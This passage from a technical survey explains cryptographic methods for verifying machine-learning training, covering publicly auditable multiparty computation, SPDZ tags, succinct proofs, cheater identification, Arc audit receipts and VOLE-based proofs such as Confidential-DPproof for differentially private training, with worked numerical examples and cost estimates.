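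The auditor gives up the information-theoretic guarantee of the SPDZ tags. A cheater who can solve the discrete logarithm problem, as a large quantum computer could, can pass the audit with any output. An audit completed before such machines exist would remain good evidence, but a developer who commits to a dataset today and opens the commitment in twenty years might by then be able to open it to a different dataset.

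*Efficient, UC-secure and Publicly Auditable MPC from OLE & VOLE-in-the-head* (Baum and Zok, 2026) keeps the 2014 plan but builds the commitments from calls to a random oracle, an idealised hash function, so it no longer needs the discrete logarithm problem to be hard. Its guarantee is still computational, as it must be when the auditor holds no secret and the cheaters control everything else.

Commitments don't keep the inputs private if all the servers collude, because the servers can add up their shares and read every input. *Publicly Auditable MPC-as-a-Service with succinct verification and universal setup* (Kanjalkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes auditability as graceful degradation, since the output remains checkable even when too many servers are corrupt to preserve confidentiality. Losing confidentiality doesn't matter to a developer that trains on its own data, because it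 already knows the data, but it would matter to a hospital that contributed patient records to a joint training run.

### The size of the record

Baum and colleagues put the online work at about twice that of SPDZ, because the servers must do to the companion r everything they do to the secret s. The numbers also get longer, because p must now equal the size of a group in which discrete logarithms are hard. In 2022, Rivinius, Reisert and colleagues compared the traffic, in *Publicly Accountable Robust Multi-Party Computation*. With 128-bit numbers, each server in SPDZ sends 256 bits per multiplication, one number for u and one for v. In a relative of the 2014 protocol that also uses Pedersen commitments, each server sends 1,008 bits, or four 252-bit numbers.

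The auditor has to read all of this because, as Bontekoe and colleagues note, verification in these protocols means going through the entire transcript. That is acceptable for elections and auctions but not for training. The small network with a million weights needs about three million multiplications per training example. With three servers and a separate triple for every multiplication, one example adds more than a gigabyte to the board. A run of 100,000 steps with 1,000 examples per step would leave over 100 petabytes, and the auditor would have to do several exponentiations for every multiplication in the run.

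### Replacing the record with a short proof

Kanjalkar and colleagues avoid the long record by having the servers jointly produce a succinct proof, one that stays short however long the computation is. The people who supply inputs post commitments to those inputs on the board. The servers compute on shares, then post the output and the proof. An auditor checks the proof against the input commitments. Veeningen had published a scheme of this type in 2017.

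The proof system turns the computation into a list of equations, roughly one per multiplication, and encodes their values as polynomials. The equations hold only if certain relations between the polynomials hold. Two different polynomials of degree at most d take the same value at no more than d points, so a test at one random point in a field of about 2²⁵⁰ elements will almost certainly expose a false relation, even when d is in the billions.

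The servers must fix their polynomials before they learn the test point, and they do this with a polynomial commitment. During setup, somebody picks a secret number τ and publishes g raised to the powers τ, τ², τ³ and so on. Anyone can use this list to commit to a polynomial φ by computing g raised to the power φ(τ), without knowing τ. The polynomial φ(X) − v is divisible by X − q only if φ(q) = v, so the servers prove that φ(q) = v by publishing g raised to the power w(τ), where w is the quotient. The auditor then checks that w(τ) · (τ − q) equals φ(τ) − v, using an operation that can compare products of hidden exponents. The real scheme also adds random terms to hide φ. The commitment and the proof are linear in φ, so each server can work on its own share of the polynomial and the results combine.

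Someone who kept τ could divide φ(τ) − v by τ − q for a false v, and the proof would pass. The setup therefore has to be a ceremony after which nobody knows τ, which is a milder form of the problem with α. Veeningen's scheme needs a separate ceremony for each program, so any bug fix requires another one. Kanjalkar and colleagues need only one ceremony for all programs up to a fixed size, which would matter to a developer who changes the training code every week. New people can also keep adding randomness to their setup. A regulator that adds its own and then deletes it does not have to trust the other contributors.

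With 32 servers and a computation of just over a million equations, the prototype took 678 seconds to make a proof of around 1.5 kilobytes, which an auditor checked in under 40 milliseconds. For an auction with 125 bidders, auditability added about 10 percent to the total running time of four minutes. Training is far larger, and although the proof spares the auditor the heavy work, the servers' work in making it grows in proportion to the computation. Proving a single example for the million-weight network would take them over half an hour, and proving the run of 100,000 steps would take more than 6,000 years.

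If one company controls all the servers, it also has no reason to split the computation among them. It could run the training on one machine and prove the result as a single prover, which would give an auditor the same assurance without the overhead of a joint protocol. Auditable multiparty computation is useful when several owners contribute data that they will not show one another.

Neither kind of audit tests whether the inputs were the right ones, and neither do tags or commitments on their own. Bontekoe and colleagues found that only one of their 37 schemes dealt with both correct computation and authentic inputs.

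### Who cheated

A failed audit shows that something is wrong with the output. *Catching MPC Cheaters* (Cunningham, Fuller and Yakoubov, 2016) points out that in the 2014 protocol it does not show which server was responsible. SPDZ's own participants also cannot tell which of them cheated. In *Cheater Detection in SPDZ Multiparty Computation*, Spini and Fehr (2016) regard this as a serious obstacle to using SPDZ in practice, because a party can stop the computation without fear of consequences.

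The proposed remedy uses the encryptions of every party's share that everyone already holds after SPDZ's preprocessing. Each encryption serves as a commitment to the share. The parties could run the usual tag check, which takes little computation, and turn to the commitments only if it fails. However, if the party who adds up the shares during a multiplication announces a wrong sum, that party may claim that Bob sent a bad share, while Bob may claim that he sent a good one. The others did not see what Bob sent, so they cannot settle the dispute.

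Spini and Fehr therefore divide an n-party computation into n blocks and check the tags after each block. When a dispute arises, the parties put both sides on a list of suspects and repeat the block with someone not on the list doing the adding. There are at most n repeats, and each redoes about one nth of the computation, so the total work at most doubles. If the list ever includes everyone, the protocol stops, and by then each honest party has identified at least one cheater, though not necessarily the same one. If a party broadcasts a wrong share, the commitments expose it and all the honest parties agree on who cheated. This case takes more computation because the number of cryptographic operations grows with the size of the task.

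A protocol has identifiable abort if, whenever a cheater stops it, the honest parties agree on the identity of at least one cheater. They can then exclude that party and start again. However, this guarantee covers only the participants, not outsiders. Alice may be certain that Bob sent her a bad share, but a regulator who did not see the message would have to rely on her word.

Cunningham and colleagues extend the 2014 audit so that a third party can also identify the cheaters. Their protocol replaces the single commitment to each secret with a commitment to each server's share, so a share that a server has altered won't match that server's commitment. They also add "openability", which lets a designated group of parties recover the inputs. A court might value this, but a developer might well refuse to take part because of it.

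Rivinius and colleagues also make the computation hard to stop by replacing additive shares with Shamir shares, which are points on a random polynomial whose value at 0 is the secret. Any t of the n shares determine the polynomial, so up to n − t servers can drop out or lie and the rest can still finish. With nine servers and t = 6, three dishonest servers cannot block the computation, but any six who pool their shares can read the data. Lowering t lets the protocol tolerate more dishonest servers but reduces the number needed to read the data.

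Rivinius and colleagues call their auditor the judge. It is a program that reads the bulletin board and returns an output and a list of cheaters. They prove that, except with negligible probability, the judge never lists an honest server and never returns a wrong output. If there is no output, the judge lists more than n − t servers, the number needed to stop the protocol. These guarantees hold even if every server is corrupt. They also cover key generation and preprocessing, whereas many earlier protocols, including the 2014 one, took the keys as given. The commitments are based on lattice problems instead of discrete logarithms, partly because lattice-based commitments fit better with the encryption that SPDZ uses.

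On a small neural network with about 118,000 multiplications and three servers, the online phase took 11 to 20 times as long as in plain SPDZ, depending on the network delay. The experiment only ran a trained model on new inputs. Training it would require many repetitions of both the forward and gradient calculations.

The property is easy to lose. *Efficient Constant-Round MPC with Identifiable Abort and Public Verifiability* (Baum, Orsini and colleagues, 2020) presents a faster design that lets any outsider confirm the result or identify a cheater. Rivinius and colleagues note that the design is not secure if all the servers collude, so it would suit a group of rival companies but not a developer using ten machines of its own.

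### Evidence that supports a penalty

In Aumann and Lindell's protocol for covert security, an inspector who opens one of the two scrambled copies and finds it bad cannot prove who made it, because anyone can make a bad copy and blame it on someone else. In 2012 Asharov and Orlandi introduced covert security with public verifiability, in which a party who detects cheating also gets a certificate that proves it to third parties. The certificate reveals nothing about the honest party's input, and a dishonest party cannot forge one to frame an innocent party.

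The party who prepares the copies digitally signs what it sends, so it can't later deny having sent a bad one. But a cheater who learns that the inspector has picked the bad copy could stop responding, leaving the inspector with no signed evidence. Asharov and Orlandi prevent this with a form of oblivious transfer. The party under inspection has to send signed material for both copies without finding out which one the inspector will open, so the inspector already holds the evidence by the time a cheater could learn that the bad copy was picked. The certificates take up less than 400 bytes in a later protocol that Baum, Orsini and colleagues cite.

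A certificate increases what a cheater stands to lose if caught. Without that proof, the cheater may lose only the trust of one business partner, rather than also facing a fine. Even if the probability of catching a cheater is only ε = 1/10, a fine of more than nine times the gain makes cheating unprofitable, and a protocol with a lower ε requires less work. This approach depends on the regulator being able to estimate the gain and collect the fine, both of which are doubtful for a frontier AI model.

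To impose a fine, a regulator has to name a company and defend the accusation before people who took no part in the computation. Neither Spini and Fehr's method nor identifiable abort alone is enough for this. Where several companies train a model together, the regulator needs a protocol that publicly identifies the cheater, such as the one by Cunningham and colleagues or the one by Rivinius and colleagues. Asharov and Orlandi's certificates would also work if at least one participant is honest, since somebody has to catch the cheater and hand over the certificate. If one developer owns all the servers, nobody will hand it over, but there is also only one suspect. A failed public audit is then enough, because the regulator doesn't need to know which of the developer's machines misbehaved.

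The developer can still decline to post a proof, and a missing proof is not evidence of false training. The rules would have to make failing to post one an offence in itself, but also allow for accidents. The judge in the protocol by Rivinius and colleagues blames every server that fails to provide a valid opening, and a server that crashed looks the same on the bulletin board as one that refused.

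## Training jointly with the verifier, and auditing later

A passed tag check in SPDZ convinces only the participants, so the most direct way to convince a regulator is to make it a participant. The developer and the regulator each run a server, hold a share of the key α, and train the model together on authenticated shares. The regulator can then rely on the check even if the developer cheats, and it never sees the training data or the weights.

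Both sides have to know the program they are running. Keller and Sun (2021) point out in *Secure Quantized Training for Deep Learning* that participants in such a run know the network's layers and settings, but not the training examples or the weights. A developer that regards its architecture and training code as trade secrets would have to show them to the regulator.

### One training step on shares

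A layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function, the activation, to each sum. For a layer with two inputs, 1.25 and 1.20, and a single output with weights 0.55 and −0.20, the sum is 0.55 × 1.25 − 0.20 × 1.20 = 0.4475. At a scale of 100, the parties hold shares of 125, 120, 55 and −20, and the sum becomes 6,875 − 2,400 = 4,475.

A real layer does this for thousands of outputs and a whole batch of examples at once, by multiplying two matrices. One Beaver triple of random matrices A, B and C = AB needs far less communication than a separate triple for every multiplication. The parties open X − A and W − B, where X holds the inputs and W the weights, and compute shares of XW with the same formula as for single numbers. With 128 examples and a layer of 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, they open about 1.1 million numbers instead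 of 256 million.

The result 4,475 is scaled by 100 twice, so the parties have to divide it by 100 before the next layer. They can't do this by each dividing their own share. Suppose the modulus is 10,007 and the shares are 9,000 and 5,482, which add up to 14,482, or 4,475 modulo 10,007. Dividing each share by 100 and rounding down gives 90 and 54, which add up to 144 instead of 44 or 45.

One common method uses a random number R from the preprocessing phase. The parties hold shares of R and of R/100, rounded down. They open 4,475 + R, divide this public number by 100, round down, and subtract their shares of the rounded R/100. If R is 3,268, they get 77 − 32 = 45. If R is 3,210, they get 76 − 32 = 44. In practice, R is so much larger than the secret that the opened sum reveals almost nothing about it, and the modulus is larger still.

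This method, called probabilistic truncation, gives 45 with probability 3/4 and 44 with probability 1/4, so the average is the correct 44.75. Keller and Sun use it because it is more efficient than rounding to the nearest number, which takes more than twice as much communication in their three-party protocol. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) reports that other researchers have since found probabilistic truncation insecure, and it uses exact truncation instead.

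The parties then apply the activation function. A common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. An ordinary processor does this with very little computation, but here neither party can tell whether the number is positive, because its own share looks random. The parties therefore convert the number into shared bits and use the sign bit, still in shares, to get a shared bit b, which is 1 for a positive number and 0 otherwise. They then multiply the number by b without either of them learning b.

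To compute the gradient, the parties work backwards from the error at the output. Each layer needs two more matrix products, one for the gradient of its weights and one to pass the error back to the layer before. Both need truncation, but the parties can reuse the bits b. If the learning rate is public, updating the weights takes only one more truncation per weight. Many optimizers also divide by a square root for every weight at every step, which is much more expensive. Keller and Sun give the total traffic for single operations among three semi-honest parties:

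| Operation | Bits sent |
|---|---|
| Multiplying two whole numbers | 192 |
| Comparison | 668 |
| Probabilistic truncation | 960 |
| Inverse square root | 9,455 |
| Division | 10,416 |
| Exponentiation | 16,303 |

The parties can add up a thousand products and truncate only the sum, so a matrix product needs fewer truncations than it has multiplications. Square roots are harder to avoid. When Keller and Sun replaced plain gradient descent with AMSGrad, an optimizer that takes square roots, traffic for one pass through the training data rose from 352 to 765 gigabytes.

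### Measured costs

Those figures are for LeNet, an image-recognition network with about 431,000 weights, which Keller and Sun trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They used MP-SPDZ, a software library of multiparty protocols, on rented servers in a local network. Three semi-honest parties reached 99.2 percent accuracy after 25 passes through the data, which took about three and a half hours. That accuracy is within 0.2 percentage points of ordinary training.

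The training time and network traffic depend heavily on how many dishonest parties the protocol tolerates. The table gives both for one pass with AMSGrad. Most of the figures are estimates from ten batches.

| Parties | Dishonest parties tolerated | Security | Time per pass | Traffic per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | semi-honest | 9 minutes | 0.8 TB |
| 3 | 1 | active | 83 minutes | 9 TB |
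| 4 | 1 | active | 20 minutes | 3 TB |
| 2 | 1 | semi-honest | 2.3 days | 52 TB |
| 3 | 2 | semi-honest | 4.1 days | 272 TB |
| 10 | 9 | semi-honest | 33 days | 13,900 TB |

For comparison, Keller and Sun ran the same fixed-point calculations on one machine without secret sharing. A pass took between a few seconds and several minutes, depending on the neural network. Two-party training is therefore at least a few hundred times slower, even when both parties follow the protocol.

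A regulator facing a possibly dishonest developer needs two parties and active security, and the table doesn't include that combination. Keller and Sun measured the combination only for single operations. An inverse square root took 63 times as much traffic as in the semi-honest version, and an exponentiation took 150 times as much. If traffic for the whole run grew by similar factors, one pass would need roughly 3 to 8 petabytes. Two machines with 12-gigabit connections would need about two to four weeks to exchange that much data, and one to two years for 25 passes. This estimate is rough because the factor for matrix products may differ.

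Other researchers have built SPDZ-based training with active security. *Secure Computation for Machine Learning With SPDZ* (2019) reported that SPDZ matched SecureML, an earlier semi-honest system, in accuracy and speed on logistic regression, which is much simpler than a neural network. *MPC-enabled Privacy-Preserving Neural Network Training against Malicious Attack* (2020) presented dedicated protocols for image-recognition networks and called their overhead affordable compared with semi-honest secure training, which is itself far slower than ordinary training.

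The largest model Lycklama and colleagues studied was BERT, a language model with 85 million weights. They estimated that three semi-honest parties with an honest majority would need 5.4 days to fine-tune it on 2,500 short texts. They did not attempt the same run with active security over a long-distance connection, which they considered "beyond the current state of the art". The fine-tuning run takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations, by the usual rule of six per weight and token. At the same speed, a training run with 10²⁵ operations would take around 900 million years. More machines would shorten that time but wouldn't reduce the total traffic.

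### What the regulator would have to supply

In two-party training, the regulator's server computes on its own shares at every step and exchanges data with the developer's server throughout. The regulator therefore needs machines and network connections on much the same scale as the developer's for the entire run. Re-running every developer's training in the clear was already too expensive for a government, and joint training would cost far more.

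Distance adds to the problem. The parties cannot start on a layer until they have finished the previous one, so each exchange of messages adds a delay. Lycklama and colleagues assume a round trip of 80 milliseconds for a long-distance connection. If a training step needed 1,000 round trips, a run of 100,000 steps would spend about three months waiting for messages. Putting the regulator's server in the developer's data centre would shorten the delay, but the regulator would then have to keep the developer from reading the key share off that server.

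The regulator also has to join before training starts, because tags provide no evidence about anything that happened before the parties created them. A regulator that joins at step 50,000 cannot check the earlier steps, and it cannot check a model that already exists. The regulator must stay online until training ends, because the developer's training run stops if the regulator's server fails.

Bringing in other organisations could make training faster. If a developer, a regulator and an independent institute each ran a server, they could use the actively secure protocol that takes 83 minutes per pass. But the regulator would have to trust the institute not to collude with the developer. Keller and Sun also tested a dealer who prepares all the random values in advance. This cut the time per pass for ten semi-honest parties from 33 days to eight hours, but it is secure only if the dealer does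 not collude with any of them.

When the joint run ends, the parties open the weights to the developer, who then holds them as an ordinary file. The developer could train the model further or deliver a different one. To detect this, the regulator needs a lasting record of the joint computation's output, such as a commitment to the final weights.

### From Cerebro to Arc

*A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (Liao, Li and Nadkarni, 2024) describes Cerebro, a platform from 2021 that uses commitments to connect joint training with a later audit. Several organisations commit to their datasets, check one another's commitments, train together on shares and all receive the finished model. If the model looks suspicious, any of them can ask for an audit.

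Joint training makes such audits more necessary because nobody sees all the data. Liao and colleagues mention a skin cancer model that treated ruler marks as a sign of melanoma because most of the pictures of malignant growths contained a ruler. Somebody looking through the pictures might notice the rulers, but the participants in a secret-shared run cannot look through all of them. The commitments prevent an organisation from submitting a cleaner dataset to the audit than it used in training. However, Lycklama and colleagues note that Cerebro can audit the organisations' datasets only one at a time, and that its commitments become too large for a complete machine-learning system.

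Their own framework, Arc, separates training, inference (using the model to answer queries) and auditing into three phases. Different servers can run each phase, and nobody has to keep secret shares from one phase to the next. Short cryptographic receipts connect the phases instead. Suppose several banks train a credit model together, and it later refuses a loan to a customer called Carol. With joint training, the receipt comes about as follows:

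1. Each bank commits to its dataset and enters the data into the joint computation. The training servers check that the data match the commitment.
2. The servers jointly draw the random numbers for training, train the model, and commit to both the random numbers and the model. They sign all the commitments with a joint signature that needs every server's participation.
3. Each bank checks that its own commitment is on the list, and signs the list too.
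4. The model's owner checks everything and keeps the receipt, which consists of the commitments and signatures.

The servers draw the random numbers jointly because whoever controls the order of the training examples can influence the model without changing any of the data. When Carol applies for a loan, the inference servers check that the model matches the receipt. Carol gets her answer and an extended receipt that also covers her application and the answer.

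If Carol later asks for an audit, the model owner and the banks must supply the model and the datasets again. The audit servers compare them with the receipt and then compute an agreed function on shares. The function might show which training examples or which parts of Carol's application most influenced the decision, or whether a similar applicant would have received the same answer. Arc allows only functions from an approved list, applied to answers the model really gave, so a dishonest customer can't use invented audit requests to extract the banks' data. The banks must keep their datasets for as long as an audit is possible, because a commitment cannot restore deleted data.

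### How Arc compares data with a receipt

The difficult part is checking that secret-shared data match a commitment without revealing the data. The parties could compute a hash of the data on shares and compare it with the published one, but this is slow for large datasets because hash functions contain many operations that require communication. Cerebro instead uses a separate Pedersen commitment for every number. The parties can combine these commitments with random coefficients and test a single total, which is much easier to compute on shares, but they have to create and store millions of commitments.

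Arc treats the data as the coefficients of a polynomial. If a bank's data are 30 and 42, the polynomial is g(B) = 30B + 42B², and the bank publishes one short polynomial commitment to it. To check the data in a later phase, the parties draw a random number β and use the shares they now hold to evaluate the polynomial at β. The evaluation takes no communication, because they only multiply their shares by public powers of β and add the results.

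With p = 101 and β = 3, the parties get 90 + 378 = 468, which is 64 modulo 101. Opening this number would reveal something about the data, so the bank first commits to a random mask, say 50, and enters it too. The parties then open 64 + 50 = 114, which is 13 modulo 101. The bank must then prove that the committed polynomial plus the mask also equals 13 at β = 3.

Suppose the bank enters 43 instead of 42 at the audit. The parties then open 22, but the bank cannot prove this value because the committed polynomial still gives 13. Two different polynomials rarely agree at a random point, so false data pass with probability at most d/p for a dataset of d numbers, plus the negligible chance of breaking the commitment. Arc's prime p has about 250 bits, so this probability is negligible even for a trillion numbers. The commitment needs the same kind of setup as the succinct proofs of Kanjalkar and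 colleagues, and Lycklama and colleagues suggest that the auditor could run it.

The methods are compared by the time each adds to a complete joint training run with three semi-honest parties on a local network. Some of the larger figures are extrapolations.

| Model | Weights | Training | Added by Arc | Added by hashing | Added by Cerebro's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3,000 | 119 seconds | 5 seconds | 545 seconds | 570 seconds |
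| LeNet | 431,000 | 123 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 2.9 hours | 22 hours |
| AlexNet variant | 3.9 million | 15 hours | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours | 8 days |
| BERT | 85 million | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days | 16 weeks |

Lycklama and colleagues report that Arc is up to 10,000 times faster than earlier methods and that its receipts are up to a million times smaller. In training, the speed figure comes from a comparison with Cerebro's method on BERT. Arc adds 100 to 150 times less time than hashing does. The size figure also comes from a comparison with Cerebro's method, which needs 11 gigabytes of storage for a BERT prediction, while Arc needs 720 bytes. Hash-based receipts are slightly smaller, at 608 bytes.

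Arc's relative overhead is larger when the model only answers a query. The check takes at least ten times as long as the query, though still only seconds to a few minutes. Much of this time is spent converting the shares, because the model runs on 64-bit numbers and the check uses arithmetic modulo a large prime.

### Whom the audit has to trust

Arc assumes that at least one party who supplies data, a model or a query, or receives a result, is honest. When a phase runs as a joint computation, at least one of its servers must also be honest, and the faster protocols need an honest majority. These assumptions still allow everyone involved in a particular phase to be dishonest. For instance, one company might control all the data, the training servers and the model, leaving the customer who later asks a question as the only honest party. The training servers' joint signature is then worthless,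 so Arc needs other evidence about the training.

The audit also needs identifiable abort, so that a party who blocks it can't stay anonymous. Otherwise, a bank that expects the audit to embarrass it could make the computation fail every time. Arc's receipts help assign blame because they fix what each party must supply. If a dataset doesn't match its commitment, its owner is at fault, and if the receipt is invalid, the person who requested the audit is at fault. For training, Arc requires only security with abort, as is common in such systems.

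Protocols with identifiable abort are slower, so Lycklama and colleagues first run the audit with a faster protocol and repeat it with the slower one only if somebody stops it. The commitments already fix the data, so nobody can submit different data the second time. Only the audit servers learn who was at fault. Lycklama and colleagues wanted outsiders to learn this too, but considered the overhead prohibitive. A regulator that wants to impose a penalty should therefore run one of the audit servers itself.

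### When the developer trained alone

Arc can also handle ordinary training in the clear, which is how a frontier developer would work. A proof of training then replaces the training servers' joint signature and shows that the committed model results from running the public training algorithm on the committed data with the committed random numbers. A regulator can act as the client, send queries and request audits, and be confident that the audit uses the same model and data. If the developer keeps training after committing, the changed model no longer matches the receipt.

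The regulator still cannot tell whether this was the only training run. In Arc's security model, a developer who controls the data, the training servers and the model may train further models privately, with datasets and random numbers it chooses. Each of these models can have a valid receipt, as long as it results from training on its own dataset. A developer could therefore train a thousand models with different random numbers and present the one it likes best. The regulator could make this harder by contributing to the random numbers before the declared run begins.

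Like any commitment, a receipt also does not establish whether the dataset was the right one. The audit functions can reveal some problems, such as training examples with an unexpected influence on an answer, but only if somebody thinks to ask about that answer.

Lycklama and colleagues use a proof of training developed by other researchers, and the training times they report are for joint training on shares. For a developer who trains alone, producing the proof takes most of the computation, and Arc's receipts add little.

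## A verifier who holds the key: the Confidential-DPproof training proof

SPDZ splits its key because any of the parties might cheat. When a developer trains alone on its own data, only the developer can cheat and only the auditor needs to check, so the auditor can hold the whole key. This is the same setup as the first example of a tag, with the developer as Bob and the auditor as Alice. The developer may see everything except the key, so nobody has to split the training data into shares or recombine the results.

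Two-party BDOZ amounts to two copies of this arrangement, one in each direction (Heath 2025, lecture notes *IT MACs and Authenticated Secret Shares*), but a training proof needs only one.

### Values, tags and keys

For every number x in the computation, the developer holds x and a tag M. The auditor holds a key K that belongs to this number and the global key Δ, which is the same for all numbers. Modulo p, they satisfy

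K = M + Δx.

This is the earlier tag t = αx + β with M in place of t, K in place of β and −Δ in place of α. Suppose p = 101, Δ = 17, x = 30 and M = 53. Then K is 53 + 17 × 30 = 563, which is 58 modulo 101. To pass off 31 as the tagged value, the developer would have to present the tag 53 − 17 = 36. It can't work this out without Δ, so its chance of guessing the tag is one in 101.

Dittmer, Ishai and Ostrovsky describe the same relation geometrically in *Line-Point Zero Knowledge and Its Applications*. The developer's x and M define a line with slope x that crosses the vertical axis at M. The auditor knows the line's height at a single horizontal position, Δ. To switch to a line with a different slope, the developer has to make it pass through the auditor's point without knowing where that point is.

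Additions still need no messages, because the developer adds the values and tags while the auditor adds the keys. To add a public number c, the developer adds it to x and leaves M unchanged, while the auditor adds Δc to K.

The arrangement also works for single bits. The equation becomes K = M ⊕ xΔ, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. Here x is a single bit, but M, K and Δ are long strings. If Δ has 128 bits, a developer has to guess all 128 to flip a tagged bit undetected.

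### How VOLE supplies the tags

The developer can't compute K without Δ, and the auditor can't compute M without x. Each side needs one of two numbers that differ by Δx. A VOLE protocol produces such pairs for a long list of numbers at once, all with the same Δ.

*Sok* (Baum, Dittmer and colleagues, 2023), a survey of proofs that use VOLE, outlines a simple way to do this with homomorphic encryption. The auditor encrypts Δ and sends the ciphertext to the developer. The developer picks a random M, uses the ciphertext to compute an encryption of M + Δx, and sends that back. The auditor decrypts it to get K. The random M hides x from the auditor, and the encryption hides Δ from the developer. Oblivious transfer, which MASCOT uses to multiply private numbers, can be used instead. Either method needs additional checks against a party who deviates from the protocol.

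With both methods, the traffic grows in proportion to the number of tags, and proving a training run may take billions of them. Newer protocols make a short list of tags in one of these ways and then expand it. The two sides produce tags for a long list of values, nearly all of them 0, and use a public linear formula to combine it with a short list of random values. The result looks random if it is hard to solve a large system of linear equations when a few of them contain errors, a problem called learning parity with noise. The setup therefore relies on a computational assumption, although the later check of the tags does not.

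VOLE puts tags on random numbers, so the developer enters its data as in SPDZ, by announcing the difference between each number and a random one. Suppose the protocol has given the developer the random number 77 with the tag 53, and the auditor the key 49. To enter 30, the developer sends 30 − 77, which is 54 modulo 101. The auditor adds 17 × 54 to the key and gets 967, or 58 modulo 101. The old tag 53 is now valid for 30, and the developer can no longer change that number.

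For bits, this difference is also a single bit regardless of tag length, which avoids the extra traffic of embedding each bit in a large field.

### Checking a multiplication

The developer knows x and y, so it can compute the product z = xy without Beaver triples and enter it as a new tagged number. The tag prevents later changes to z, but the developer might have entered the wrong product in the first place. The auditor can detect this using only the keys. The auditor computes K_x·K_y − Δ·K_z, and replacing each K with M + Δ times the value gives

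K_x·K_y − Δ·K_z

= (M_x + Δx)(M_y + Δy) − Δ(M_z + Δz)

= M_x·M_y + Δ(x·M_y + y·M_x − M_z) + Δ²(xy − z).

If z is the correct product, the last term is 0, leaving A₀ + A₁Δ, where A₀ = M_x·M_y and A₁ = x·M_y + y·M_x − M_z. The developer knows every value in A₀ and A₁, so it can send both to the auditor, who tests whether A₀ + A₁Δ equals the result from the keys.

Here is an example with Δ = 17:

| | Value (developer) | Tag (developer) | Key (auditor) |
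|---|---|---|---|
| x | 30 | 53 | 58 |
| y | 42 | 83 | 90 |
| z = xy | 48 | 12 | 20 |

The auditor computes 58 × 90 − 17 × 20 = 4,880, which is 32 modulo 101. The developer, also working modulo 101, computes A₀ = 53 × 83 = 56 and A₁ = 30 × 83 + 42 × 53 − 12 = 58. Since 56 + 17 × 58 = 1,042 is also 32 modulo 101, the product passes the check.

Now suppose the developer enters 49 as the product, again with the tag 12. The auditor's key for z becomes 37, and the result from the keys is 46 instead of 32. To pass, the developer has to send a different A₀ and A₁, which it can choose to work for two guesses at the key. For the guesses 3 and 17, it adds 3 × 17 = 51 to A₀ and subtracts 3 + 17 = 20 from A₁, which gives 6 and 38. The auditor's key is 17, so it computes 6 + 17 × 38 = 652, which is 46 modulo 101, and accepts.

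The developer was lucky that Δ was one of its two guesses. It can't add a third guess, because a false product passes only if Δ solves a quadratic equation, which has at most two solutions modulo the prime p. A false product therefore passes with probability at most 2/p.

The developer adds random masks A₀* and A₁* to A₀ and A₁ before sending them, because the auditor could otherwise combine A₀ and A₁ with the keys to learn something about x and y. The auditor already has the matching number B* = A₀* + A₁*Δ from VOLE and adds it to the other side of the test.

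As in SPDZ, one test can cover the whole computation by combining the checks on each multiplication, with powers of a random number as coefficients. The auditor draws this number after the developer has entered all its values, and the developer then sends only two masked totals. Yang, Sarkar and colleagues prove in *QuickSilver* that a false computation with t multiplications passes with probability at most (t + 3)/p. This bound again grows with the length of the computation, so a long training run needs keys of about 128 bits.

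With a 61-bit prime, QuickSilver proves 4.8 million multiplications per second on one processor thread, and the developer sends one number per multiplication. It also has a shortcut for sums of products. If z should equal x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ, the auditor adds up the n products of keys and subtracts Δ·K_z once. The term with Δ² is then 0 exactly when the sum is right, so the developer needn't enter the individual products. This helps with neural networks because matrix products consist of such sums. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes about a billion multiplications, and QuickSilver proves the result in 10 seconds with 25 megabytes of traffic. It needs one gigabyte of memory, compared with 148 gigabytes for the best earlier system. A successor, *JesseQ* (2025), reports further gains of 40 to 200 percent on matrix products and similar tasks.

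The imagined run of 100,000 steps on a network with a million weights contains about 3 × 10¹⁴ multiplications. At QuickSilver's speed without the shortcut, one thread would need about two years to prove them, compared with the 6,000 years estimated for the jointly produced succinct proof. This leaves out rounding and activation functions, which can take more work than the multiplications.

### What Confidential-DPproof proves

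Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential-DPproof*, use these techniques to prove that a developer trained a model with a stated level of privacy. A model can reveal information about its training data, such as whether a particular patient's record was among them. Differential privacy limits how much the result of training can depend on any one record. A training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

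Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With ε = 0.55 and δ = 1/100,000, replacing one person's record can make a result at most 1.73 times as likely, apart from the extra term δ.

This ε is unrelated to the deterrence factor, which uses the same letter. A small privacy ε is good because the model then reveals little about each person, whereas a small deterrence factor makes cheating likely to succeed. The probability that Confidential-DPproof misses a false computation is negligible whether the privacy ε is 0.1 or 10.

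The standard way to train with differential privacy is a modified form of gradient descent called DP-SGD. Each step works as follows:

1. The developer draws a random batch of l examples and computes a separate gradient for each.
2. It shortens every gradient g that is longer than a limit C, by multiplying it by C/‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length. This limits the influence of any single example.
3. It adds up the shortened gradients and adds random noise to every coordinate, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC.
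4. It divides the total by l and moves the weights against the result, as in ordinary training.

The privacy level follows from σ, the batch size, the dataset size and the number of steps. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company has a reason to add less noise than it claims, or none.

The auditor needs evidence about the training itself, because tests on the finished model cannot confirm the claim. These tests attack the model, and a successful attack gives a lower bound on ε, but a better attack might always exist and raise that bound. Shamsabadi and colleagues cite one audit that established a lower bound of 1.6 for a model whose theoretical upper bound was 8. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) proves that a training algorithm can pass any test of this kind and still offer no privacy guarantee.

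With Confidential-DPproof, the developer announces the ε and δ it will achieve and agrees with the auditor on the batch size, noise level and all other settings. It then enters its dataset with each bit authenticated under the auditor's tags, which prevent the developer from changing the data later. It proves that running DP-SGD on this dataset with the agreed settings produces its model. The auditor sees neither the data nor the weights, and calculates ε from the settings using a public formula.

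The proof represents all of training, including floating-point arithmetic, as operations on bits. The developer can therefore train with floating-point numbers instead of fixed-point ones, but has to prove each of the many bit operations in every floating-point multiplication.

### Randomness that neither side controls

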